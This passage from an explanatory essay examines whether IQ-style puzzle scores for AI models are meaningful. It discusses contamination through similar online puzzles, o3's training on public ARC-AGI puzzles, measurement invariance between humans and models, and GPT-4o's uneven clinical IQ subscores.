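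New puzzles can also resemble old ones. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 were already online in a similar form, though most of these were easy. The problem is probably worse for matrix puzzles, because so many of them use the same few rules, such as rotating a shape or adding a dot in each box.

Training can therefore prepare a model for the offline test without exposing it to the test itself. According to CryptoSlate, TrackingAI acknowledges that models may have had indirect exposure or learned the format. OpenAI's o3 is a documented example of such preparation for another test, ARC-AGI, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. François Chollet, co-founder of the organisation that runs the test, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) that an o3 system trained on the public ARC puzzles had scored 75.7% on a semi-private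 set. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

Practising on matrix puzzles, as people do for IQ tests, isn't memorisation, since o3 still had to solve puzzles it hadn't seen. But practice would raise a model's public and offline scores together, so the gap between them wouldn't show it. Some of the 52-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 could be improvement at this one type of puzzle.

### Whether IQ means the same thing for a model

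An offline score free of contamination would still not be an IQ in the usual sense. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) bases this objection on measurement invariance, the requirement that a test measure the same thing in different groups. A person and an AI model with the same underlying ability should have the same chance of solving any given puzzle. If they don't, equal scores can reflect different abilities. Researchers can check this by fitting the same statistical model to people's answers and to AI models' answers and comparing the results. There is no record of anyone doing this for Lott's tests.

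Some evidence suggests that the tests would fail such a check. Mensa Norway's puzzles are supposed to get progressively harder, yet in September 2026 more models solved puzzle 35 than puzzle 33. Putting the puzzles into words may also change how hard they are for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) cites an average human score of 81% on picture matrices, while nine people in a pilot averaged 43% on matrices made of text symbols. The pilot was tiny and used different puzzles, but it's a reason to doubt that norms for picture puzzles apply to verbal descriptions of them.

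A person's IQ is useful largely because mental abilities tend to be correlated, so a matrix score helps predict the others. This is much less true of models. When Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave GPT-4o an adapted version of a standard clinical IQ test, it scored 141 for verbal comprehension and 58 for perceptual reasoning, so an average would not accurately describe either ability.

The best reply is that the scores can track progress even if they don't mean what they would for people. Jaš defends IQ testing as a "pragmatic and interpretable" way to measure progress and says he isn't claiming human-equivalent cognition. Models can also be compared without the IQ scale. If o3 solves many more unpublished puzzles than GPT-4o, it is better at those puzzles, whatever the score would mean for a person. That is enough to support Lott's original comparison of o1 with its rivals, but not CryptoSlate's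 statement that GPT-5.4 Pro has a higher IQ than 99.96% of people.
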